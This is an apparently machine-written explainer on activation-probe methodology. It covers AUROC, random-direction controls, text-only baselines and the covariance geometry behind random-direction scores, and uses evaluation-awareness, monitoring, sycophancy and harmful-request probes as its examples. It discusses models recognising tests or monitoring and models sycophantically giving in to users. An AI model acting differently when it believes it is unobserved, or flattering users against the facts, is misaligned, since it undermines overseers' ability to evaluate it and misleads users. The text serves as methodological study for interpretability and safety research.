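# Random-direction controls for activation probes, and why a high AUROC can reflect text differences

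## What an activation probe is and how AUROC grades it

An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model instead of the text the model writes. Researchers build probes to find out whether a model internally contains certain information, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt looks like a test. The probe gives each prompt a score, and researchers usually summarize its performance with the AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is what guessing would get.

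A high AUROC shows that two groups of prompts get different scores, but not why. If the groups also differ in wording, format or length, the probe may separate them by one of those differences, and sometimes a randomly chosen direction separates them too. This is why researchers compare probes with random directions. Most of the direct evidence on this control comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints by one or a few authors, so the individual numbers deserve some caution.

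### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the word "cat" might become token number 1777, and the model looks up the vector for that number.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and adds the result to the vector it received, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about money. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token. Llama 2 7B Chat, the model Braun studied, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers.

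Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is an arrow of length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is a score that measures how far the activation lies along the arrow. Probes are based on the idea that models encode at least some human concepts along such directions. Braun reviews the evidence and finds good support for this idea for some concepts, but judges the claim that all or nearly all concepts work this way "almost certainly false".

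### Building a probe and applying it

Suppose a researcher wants to build a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that someone is testing it. She collects some prompts that signal a test and others that signal ordinary use, runs the model on all of them, and stores the activations from one layer.

Each prompt has many tokens, so she has to decide which activations count. She can take a single position: *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reads off the last token, by which point the model has processed everything before it. Or she can average over tokens, a step known as pooling. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) writes the pooled score for a prompt as

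score = (1/|P|) × Σ (h_p · u), summed over the positions p in P

where P is the chosen set of token positions, h_p the activation at position p, and u the probe's direction. Averaging the token scores gives the same result as projecting the average activation, so every word of the prompt has a say in the outcome, including words that only set up the format.

The simplest way to find a probe's direction is the difference of means, which subtracts one class's average activation from the other's and rescales the result to length 1. For example, if each activation had three numbers instead of thousands, the test prompts might average (4, 3, 1) and the ordinary prompts (1, −1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new prompt with activation (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×5 = 2.0. The large third number doesn't affect the score because the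 class averages don't differ on that axis.

Logistic regression fits a direction to the same labelled activations. It assigns each activation a probability of belonging to the positive class, 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)), and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights then serve as the direction. As Braun points out, this can do better than the difference of means when the two clouds of points overlap along the line between their centres but a slanted cut would separate them. However, it can also overfit more easily. Braun works with 250 contrast pairs, which give 500 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With so many more dimensions than points, some direction will almost always split the training data perfectly, even if the labels are scrambled.

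In practice the two recipes can produce similar directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in a 28-layer model, reports an average cosine of about 0.85 between them, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 32 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both directions separated the classes almost perfectly.

A direction can fit its training data by luck, so the researcher scores it on other prompts. She can hold these back from the collection she trained on, as Braun does, using 250 items from each dataset for training and 500 for testing. A good held-out score rules out a fluke of the particular training items, but the probe may still rely on quirks that run through the whole collection. For example, if every test-like prompt has lettered answer options, those options help the probe on the held-out prompts too.

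A harder check is to apply the direction, without refitting it, to a different collection. Researchers call this zero-shot or out-of-distribution testing. A quirk of the training collection then raises the AUROC only if the new collection shares it or has another quirk that lies along the same direction.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold moves. Braun also gives an equivalent definition that is easier to work with: the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. This is the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

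Say four testing prompts, the positive class, score 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.6, and four deployment prompts score 2.7, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8.

| Testing score | Deployment scores below it | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.7, 1.2, 0.3, −0.8 | 4 |
| 2.4 | 1.2, 0.3, −0.8 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 1.2, 0.3, −0.8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, −0.8 | 2 |

The testing prompt has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 100 to each doesn't change it. Reversing the probe's direction reverses the order in every pair and gives an AUROC of 0.25. For this reason, some studies fold the AUROC, meaning they report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC.

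Computing AUROC doesn't require the threshold that a probe needs to give a yes-or-no verdict on a single prompt. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* reports an AUROC of 0.8136 for its best layer on 120 held-out items, and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.7667 at the best threshold. That threshold came from the same 120 items, so the balanced accuracy is probably a little too high.

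### Evaluation-awareness probes and the stages_oversight split

Several studies relevant to random directions use the same test, the stages_oversight split of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Laine and colleagues published this benchmark in 2024 to measure what models can tell about their own circumstances. The split has 400 items, 200 labeled "testing" and 200 labeled "deployment". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the testing items as synthetic multiple-choice meta-questions, roughly questions about how a model would answer or behave, and the deployment items as real user requests. One sample item asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a project-planning technique.

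Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for later work in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built difference-of-means directions at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using six training sets. The set they came to prefer has 203 short questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options Yes and No. They ran every question twice, once with each answer letter filled in, and took the difference between the activations at the letter. They varied which letter stood for Yes across the set so that the effect of the letter itself would cancel out. They then projected the activation at each token of a stages_oversight prompt onto the direction and averaged the projections.

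That probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. With 200 items on each side there are 40,000 pairs, so it ranked about 32,600 of them correctly. A probe built from 280 items of the stages_oversight split scored only slightly higher, at 0.829, and the weakest of the six probes scored 0.642. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best layer for each probe by its score on stages_oversight, so the small gap between 0.816 and 0.829 is somewhat weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

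Two other studies applied the same method to more models, and both treated the AUROC as a measurement of the model. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness grows with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, found best-layer AUROCs between 0.586 and 0.873, and did not find this pattern within model families.

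Manek also notes that the direction comes from activations at a single answer letter, while the test score averages over the whole prompt, so a higher score does not simply mean "more evaluation-like". He treats deployment as the positive class and uses the AUROC only to measure how well the scores separate the two classes.

### What the figure leaves open

AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, regardless of what produced the scores. If lettered answer options appear in the testing prompts and not in the others, a direction that tracks those options would order the same pairs correctly as one that tracks recognition of a test. This is a real concern for stages_oversight, because Noël found that a classifier that only counts words separates its two halves almost perfectly. Zero-shot testing does not remove the concern because, as Noël argues, any direction correlated with prompt format or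 source will separate these classes, whatever data it came from.

The AUROC also doesn't show whether the model uses the difference. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) write in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that probe accuracy reflects "decodability, not causal utility". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between what a model encodes, how it behaves, and which internal features cause the behaviour.

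In Manek's tests of 11 models, a higher probe AUROC did not always mean that a model was better at answering when asked directly whether each item was evaluation or deployment. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but answered correctly 50.8% of the time. Only 60% of its answers were readable, so it may have failed partly because it had trouble following the instructions. Gemma 2 2B had a lower AUROC, 0.756, but answered correctly 77% of the time. To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to alter the activations along it and check whether the output changes.

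Random directions help researchers investigate why the classes separate, which AUROC alone does not show. A researcher draws each of the direction's numbers from a bell curve, rescales the result to length 1, and scores the same prompts at the same layer by the same rule as the probe. Because the draw doesn't use the labels, any relation between the direction and the concept is coincidental.

Published results for random-direction controls vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.517 for theirs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested how well directions separate MASK benchmark prompts from real user conversations. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, so the paper attributes its probe's separation to the trained direction. But in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probing case study on a different concept, 95% of random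 directions at one layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would be unremarkable there. An average near 0.5 doesn't rule out such a wide spread, because a direction that scores 0.9 and its reverse, which scores 0.1, average to 0.5.

Scoring a random direction therefore measures only how high an AUROC a direction chosen without any information about the probe's target can reach on these prompts, at this layer and under this scoring rule.

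## How wording, format and length make two prompt sets separable

Two sets of prompts usually differ in more than the concept a researcher wants to study, because they come from different sources. In stages_oversight, for example, the prompts labeled "testing" are also the ones that are multiple-choice, were written for a benchmark, and use the vocabulary that comes with both.

### How a label comes to coincide with the text

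The two classes often come from different datasets. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, following earlier work in taking the harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. These datasets also differ in topic and probably in style.

Two classes of prompts can differ in wording even when they come from the same source. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a probe to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples, but found that the first examples relied too heavily on specific words to convey the stakes. A probe trained on them could have learned to detect little more than those words.

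Length can also correlate with the label. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. To stop their probes from using length, they removed the longest and shortest conversations from each class until the average lengths matched.

A difference in how often one word appears can produce a high AUROC. For example, a score could be 1 if a prompt contains the word "choices" and 0 if it doesn't. If 90% of testing prompts and 10% of deployment prompts contain the word, then in a random pair of one testing and one deployment prompt, only the testing prompt contains it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The two prompts tie in another 18% of pairs, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. This is higher than the AUROC of most published evaluation-awareness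 probes, even though the word has nothing to do with recognizing a test.

These differences carry over into the activations because the residual stream starts from the token embeddings. A prompt full of answer options therefore produces different activations from a chatty request, whatever else the model computes about either. Averaging over tokens keeps the difference. If lettered options take up 40 of a prompt's 100 tokens, 40% of the activations in the average come from the options.

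In the extreme case, the classes differ only by a single tag. One informal audit examined a probe for whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. A tag in the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message) set the condition, and the probe separated monitored from unmonitored prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. When the auditor deleted the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length instead barely changed the AUROC, so missing text in general didn't cause the drop.

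The drop to 0.50 without the tag doesn't quite show that the probe merely read the tag. The tag was also what let the model infer that it was under observation, so a probe that tracked this belief would have dropped to 0.50 as well. These prompts can't distinguish the two explanations, because the tag and the belief always occur together. A better test would use some prompts that announce the monitoring in other words, without the tag, and others that include the tag where it means nothing.

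### Measuring the difference with a text-only classifier

A researcher can train a classifier on the text alone to measure how well the text predicts the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for unsafe prompts, describes a typical procedure.

First, each prompt becomes a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. The number is the count of that word in the prompt, adjusted so that rare words weigh more than common ones. This weighting is known as TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its simplest form it is

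weight = count × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of prompts and n is the number of prompts that contain the word. In a collection of 400 prompts, a word that occurs in 380 of them gets a weight of about 0.05 per occurrence, while a word that occurs in 40 gets about 2.3.

Second, a logistic regression on word counts learns how strongly each word indicates one class or the other. The probe in *Linear Probes Transfer* is also a logistic regression, but it uses activations instead of word counts. The researcher divides the prompts into folds, trains the classifier on all but one, scores the prompts in the remaining fold, and repeats this until every prompt has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The study uses the same eight folds for the probe and the text classifiers.

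The study tries four kinds of input: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters alone. Length needs no training because it is already a score. The best of the four serves as the baseline, which is sensible because a weak text classifier would make the probe look better than it is. Even the best one gives only a lower bound on how well the text alone separates the two prompt sets. For instance, word counts ignore word order, so they can miss differences in sentence structure.

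Noël trained a classifier on stages_oversight using plain word counts. With 725 features and five folds, it reached an AUROC of 0.993, so it put only about 280 of the 40,000 pairs in the wrong order.

Two checks support this figure. Five of the 400 items repeat the text of another item, which could let the classifier memorize the answer. Noël therefore kept identical texts in the same fold, and the AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.993. Noël also retrained the classifier on twenty random shuffles of the labels. The AUROC averaged 0.515, with a spread of 0.046, so having more features than prompts did not by itself produce a high score.

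Among the words the classifier relied on, "choice", "choices", "would", "say" and "something" pointed to testing, and "write", "message", "de", "me" and "that" pointed to deployment. The first group fits multiple-choice questions about what a model would say, and the second fits people's requests, with "de" probably coming from requests in other languages. None of the ten words refers to tests or evaluation.

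Length alone separated the two halves of stages_oversight with an AUROC of only 0.595, so trimming them to equal length would do little to make the test harder.

Wording and length also separate the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used in 2024 to study why models refuse requests. When Noël ran the same check on them as on Stages_oversight, word counts again reached 0.993 and length alone reached 0.799. A classifier that only counted characters would therefore look like a fairly good refusal probe on those prompts.

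### Comparing a text classifier with a probe fairly

Noël warns against concluding that counting words works better than reading activations because the text classifier scored 0.993 and Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored 0.816. The classifier trained on labelled stages_oversight items, about 320 in each round, while the probe's direction came from a separate set of questions. This made the classifier's task much easier.

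A high text-only AUROC shows that the prompts contain a shortcut, but not that a particular probe uses it. Comparing the text-only classifier with the probe requires using the same training and test sets for both. Several studies have done something close to this, with quite different results.

Baez and colleagues started with conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's not correct." The model then either gives in or holds its position. GPT-5 labelled each conversation, and the final datasets had 500 examples of each class. The probes used activations from the end of the conversation, while the text classifier used TF-IDF on the model's reply.

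| Model | Type of sycophancy | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, the probe scores only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the word counts. Each test set held about 100 conversations, so that gap is too small to show that the activations add anything, even though the probe scores are averages over five random splits.

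For Llama, and especially for opinions, the activations seem to hold something that the word counts miss.

Baez and colleagues also found that probes trained on one type of sycophancy worked well on the other type in Gemma (AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91) but much less well in Llama (0.70 and 0.61). They infer that Gemma represents the two types similarly. Shared phrases could produce the same pattern, since Gemma's sample replies include "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" for a factual claim and "You're right to push back" for an opinion. Their steering experiments, in which they change the activations and watch the model's behaviour, support the inference better than the AUROCs do.

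Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared text classifiers with probes on several concepts. Their probes on Qwen 2.5 7B had nearly the same AUROC for toxicity (0.976), sentiment (0.975) and jailbreaking, or attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules (0.974). TF-IDF came close to the probes on toxicity and jailbreaking but fell clearly behind on sentiment, plausibly because a few insults can mark a message as toxic, while "good" and "not good" share their most informative word. Probe AUROCs can therefore be almost identical even when the prompt sets differ greatly in how well wording alone separates them.

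Lee and Kondor also found that TF-IDF performs best when the same distinctive keywords appear in the training and test prompts. It performed substantially worse when they held keywords out, matched the vocabulary of the test prompts, or trained it on few labelled examples.

McKenzie and colleagues provide the clearest case of a probe beating word statistics. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using synthetic messages from GPT-4o, then tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with tool use. Its AUROC averaged about 0.92. The best of several text classifiers trained on the same data did significantly worse, so what the probe learned carried over to new kinds of text better than word statistics did.

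The comparison put the word counter at a slight disadvantage, though, because McKenzie and colleagues had already removed training messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. The probe was also sensitive to individual words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they deleted "emergency".

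### When the concept itself shows in the words

A good dataset can have a high text-only score, because some concepts consist largely of what people write. For example, GPT-5 decided whether a reply was sycophantic by reading it, so the label describes the reply's wording. Removing every phrase that signals agreement would also remove the sycophancy.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tests how well classifiers can match descriptions to emotions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. TF-IDF was right 54.6% of the time, and the best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer, which contain no context, scored 54.5%. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%. Individual words therefore account for roughly 45 points of the best probe's 54-point gain over guessing. The other 9 points probably depend on how the model combines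 the words.

Whether the 45 points count against the probe depends on the claim. A probe used to flag toxic messages can rely on toxic words, and the only question is whether it is worth using when a word counter takes less compute. More evidence is needed to claim that a probe detects a model's recognition of being tested, because the model could process the word "choices" without recognizing that it is being tested.

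Some words that distinguish the two prompt sets are legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. The phrase "this is an evaluation" is good evidence that the model is being tested, and a probe should respond to it. The list of distinguishing words is therefore at least as useful as the text classifier's AUROC. On stages_oversight, the list consists of format and request words, so this argument is a weak defence of that split.

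### Matching the text

The obvious remedy is to match the two classes as closely as possible on everything except the concept. Balancing length is the easiest step, but it removes only one difference. Baez and colleagues balanced length, and TF-IDF still reached 0.97 on Gemma's factual replies. McKenzie and colleagues went further by filtering out examples with words that give away the class, but this misses any such words the filter doesn't cover.

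Noël used a stricter method to build directions. Each prompt consisted of a task and a framing, which is the text around the task that announces either an evaluation or ordinary use. The task text was identical, byte for byte, in both classes, so the tasks could not differ in topic or format, but the framings still differed in wording.

The directions depended heavily on that wording. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions built from different pairs of framings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, although all the pairs were meant to capture the same concept. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. Matching the tasks made the direction very stable, but it largely captured the particular framing.

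Schwarz instead used matched pairs to test probes trained on ordinary, unmatched data. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might be for help deploying malware, and the other for help analyzing it during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the 450 pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one. The main test uses 70 of them.

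Schwarz built difference-of-means probes for five models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, pooling tokens by taking the largest value on each axis instead of the average. Schwarz also trained two TF-IDF classifiers, one on words and one on character sequences, using the same 200 prompts. The probes and classifiers were then tested, without refitting, on the matched pairs and on a broad set of 320 harmful AdvBench prompts and 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

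| Classifier | Broad AUROC | Matched AUROC | Pairs in the right order, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 |
| Probe, Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 |
| Word TF-IDF | 0.976 | 0.535 | 41 |
| Character TF-IDF | 0.987 | 0.567 | 49 |

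On the broad set, the word counters score within about 0.02 of the probes, so an AUROC of 0.99 there is little evidence of what a probe has found. On the matched pairs, the word counters fall almost to chance and the probes' AUROC drops by between 0.14 and 0.30. The drop also appears for all five models on each of the three other groups of pairs.

The probes' remaining lead suggests that they detect more than the particular words in their training prompts, but it doesn't show that they detect harmful intent. A word counter can't use a word that was absent from its training data, while a model's activations are likely to be similar for words with similar meanings. So a probe that responds to dangerous-sounding language in general would also beat the word counters here.

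The last column of the table helps explain the probes' losses. Within a pair, the harmful request usually scores higher than its harmless partner. But AUROC also compares requests from different pairs, and a harmless question about a dangerous topic can score higher than a harmful question about a milder topic. Topic seems to affect the score a good deal, which is hard to see in the broad set because most of its harmful prompts are about dangerous topics and most of its harmless prompts are not.

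Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts from the original datasets. The probes then wrongly flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs. Schwarz calls this combination of excellent broad scores and poor decisions on matched requests the "Entanglement Wall". Three of the five probes met all the criteria set for it in advance, and the other two gave mixed results.

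The activations can still contain the relevant information despite this failure. Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs for three of the models, and these classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The original probes had learned a direction that worked for the broad contrast but only partly for the narrower one.

But text classifiers trained on the matched pairs also did well, with AUROCs of about 0.95 for both versions of TF-IDF. Some difference in wording is unavoidable, since a request to deploy malware and a request to analyze it have to differ in at least a few words. Some may come from patterns in the output of the language models that drafted the pairs, or from the preferences of the one person who selected them. An automated judge rated the two requests as sharing a topic in 93% of cases, but a form in only 72%. Matched prompts therefore need their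 own text-only baseline, with both members of each pair in the same fold, as in Schwarz's test.

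## Why a random direction can separate two prompt sets

If a text classifier can tell two prompt sets apart, we should expect some direction in activation space to separate them too. Why a random direction can do so is less obvious, because in a space with thousands of axes almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared harmful with harmless requests in 12 small models. The random directions were about 88 degrees from the difference-of-means direction on average, yet their folded AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

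A random direction captures very little of the difference between the classes, but also very little of the variation within each class. AUROC depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation, so the two reductions largely cancel.

### The gap and the spread along a random direction

Let δ be the difference between the two class means, and let d be the number of axes. The within-class covariance Σ is a table that records how much the activations of one class vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Along a direction u, the class averages are δ·u apart, and the scores within a class have variance uᵀΣu. The separation d′ (read "d-prime") is the gap measured in standard deviations:

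d′ = (δ·u) / √(uᵀΣu)

Now suppose u is random. Its squared entries add up to 1 and no axis is favoured, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The product of two different entries is positive as often as negative, so it averages zero. This gives

average of (δ·u)² = |δ|²/d

average of uᵀΣu = tr(Σ)/d

Here |δ|² is the squared distance between the class means. The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances on all the axes, which equals the average squared distance of an activation from its own class mean. Dividing the first line by the second gives the typical squared separation along a random direction:

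d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ) = R

Noël gives this derivation in an appendix. The result depends on R, the squared distance between the class centres divided by the typical squared distance of a prompt from its own centre. The number of dimensions cancels out, so a wider model doesn't automatically have a lower random baseline. The result is approximate because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

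The last step turns d′ into an AUROC. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same variance. If we draw one positive and one negative example, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the gap, and its variance is twice that of a single score. The positive example wins when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

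where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Classes one standard deviation apart therefore give an AUROC of Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

### What the best probe can do instead

A trained probe can choose its direction. The direction that maximizes d′ is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, known as the Fisher direction, and it achieves

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

If the axes vary independently, this formula divides the squared gap on each axis by that axis's variance and adds up the results. For a random direction, the total squared gap is divided by the total variance. One very noisy axis can therefore make most random directions separate the two sets poorly, while the best probe gives that axis little weight.

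Suppose two independent axes have variances 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 1 on each. The difference-of-means direction weights both axes equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.56. The Fisher direction weights the noisier axis a hundredth as much as the other and reaches 0.76.

A trained probe has another advantage when several axes share noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a probe can put weight on an axis just to cancel noise that this axis shares with an informative one. The probe's weights therefore don't have to point along the difference between the classes.

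Estimating Σ⁻¹ reliably takes many examples, so researchers often simplify. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 2,304-dimensional activations but computes the correction only within the 200 directions along which the activations vary most. It uses the corrected direction to measure accuracy and the plain difference of means for everything else.

### Worked numbers for equal variance

In the simplest case, the activations vary equally and independently on every axis, so the difference of means is also the best direction, and its squared separation is d × R. With d = 4,096 and R = 0.05, this is about 205, so the class means are about 14 standard deviations apart along this direction and the probe's AUROC is practically 1. Along a random direction, the typical separation is only √0.05, or 0.22 standard deviations.

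Random directions give different AUROCs, so it helps to know the average. The formula below is a new calculation based on the same assumptions, not a result from Noël's paper. When variance is equal, d′ for a random direction is very nearly √R × z, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The folded AUROC is then Φ(√(R/2) × |z|), which is the probability that a second, independent draw w falls below √(R/2) × |z|.

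We can plot z and w as a point in a plane. The cloud of possible points is round, so the probability of any wedge is its angle as a share of the full circle. The points with w above √(R/2) × |z| form a wedge around the upward axis. Subtracting its share from 1 leaves

average folded AUROC = 1/2 + arctan(√(R/2))/π

with the arctangent in radians. The formula gives 0.5 when R is zero and approaches 1 as R grows, as it should. There is also an exact check at R = 2. The unfolded AUROC is then Φ(z), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Folding spreads it evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the average must be 0.75, and the formula gives the same number.

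| R | Best probe, d = 4,096 | Average random direction, folded | Level that 1 random direction in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In most of the table, the probe separates the classes perfectly and random directions separate them poorly. For random directions to average an AUROC of 0.75, the squared distance between the class centres must be twice the typical squared distance from an activation to its class centre. For an average of 0.90, it must be 19 times as large. If activations varied equally on every axis, a random direction would rarely come close to a good probe unless the two prompt sets formed tight clusters that were far apart.

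A single draw can mislead, as the last column shows. At R = 0.5 the average is only 0.65, but one random direction in 20 scores above 0.84. The 0.09–0.91 band in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* would correspond to an R of about 0.9.

Small samples also raise R. Even if two prompt sets came from the same source, their averages would differ by chance, which adds about 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ to R, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of prompts in the two classes. With 200 prompts in each class, this adds 0.01, which by itself is enough for an average folded AUROC of 0.52. With 20 in each, it adds 0.1, enough for an average of 0.57.

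The spread of published random AUROCs gives a rough estimate of R. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* reports a mean AUROC of 0.476, without folding, and a standard deviation of 0.102 for ten random directions at the probe's best layer. Under the equal-variance formula, that spread corresponds to an R of about 0.14. If the 120 test items were split evenly, about 0.03 of that R would come from sample size alone. Ten draws give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, so the true R could easily be half or twice as large.

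*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* gives an example of a small R. The AUROCs of its random directions stayed in a narrow band around 0.5 at every layer. A large R would have produced a wide band, even with the same average. The study used activations from only the last token, so a format difference earlier in the prompt could affect the score only through what the model had carried forward to that token.

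### When a few axes carry most of the variation

Real activations vary more along some axes than others. In the extreme case, nearly all the variation within each class lies along one axis, and the classes also differ along it. A random direction gives some weight to every axis, but the other axes vary so little that they barely affect the score. The score is then roughly the position on the main axis multiplied by a constant, which either preserves the order of the prompts or reverses it.

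So if the main axis has an AUROC of 0.9, almost every random direction has an AUROC of about 0.9 or 0.1. The exceptions are directions almost exactly perpendicular to the axis. If the axis carries 99% of the variance, the other axes contribute more than half of the score's variance for only about 8% of random directions.

With a single dominant axis, the squared separation is R for practically every random direction, instead of only on average, so an AUROC of 0.90 requires an R of 3.3 rather than 19.

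A dominant axis can also hide a difference between the classes. If both classes have the same average on that axis, it adds only noise, and the AUROC of random directions stays near 0.5 however well the classes separate along other axes. A probe that gives the dominant axis no weight could still separate them perfectly. A low random baseline therefore doesn't rule out a large difference between the prompts.

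One axis isn't always enough to explain the random scores in Llorente-Saguer's study, which also scored prompts along the axis on which the harmless requests varied most. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, that axis scored 0.68 and the random direction 0.64. In Qwen3.5 0.8B, the axis scored only 0.57 and the random direction 0.69, so other axes must have contributed.

Most cases probably lie between one axis and thousands. Researchers describe them with an effective dimension, usually the participation ratio:

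effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The λ's are the variances of the activations along their principal axes, which are perpendicular axes along which the activations are uncorrelated. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) explains that the ratio is the number of dimensions with equal variance that would produce the same concentration of variance. It equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if one axis has all the variance. If one of 100 axes has variance 100 and the other 99 each have variance 1, the ratio is only 3.9.

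The effective dimension also determines how far the variance along one random direction tends to be from the average, tr(Σ)/d. When the effective dimension is well below d, the typical relative deviation is about √(2/effective dimension), which is 10% at an effective dimension of 200 and 32% at 20. The formula for R therefore describes individual directions poorly when the effective dimension is low.

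The measured ratio is often far below the width of the model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports it for six models on ordinary encyclopedia text. At the final layer, it was 1.2 in GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 axes, and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584. Pythia 70M, with only 512 axes, had the highest value, 113. In the middle layers of the three Qwen models, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.09, and in Qwen2.5 7B a single axis held at least 99% of the variance.

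Other measurements also show that variance is concentrated, though not always to the same degree. Oskin's 768-wide models had an effective dimension of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the end. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal axes held 40–90% of the variation in models with roughly 5,000 axes. It first rescaled every activation to length 1, so a few unusually long activations can't explain the result.

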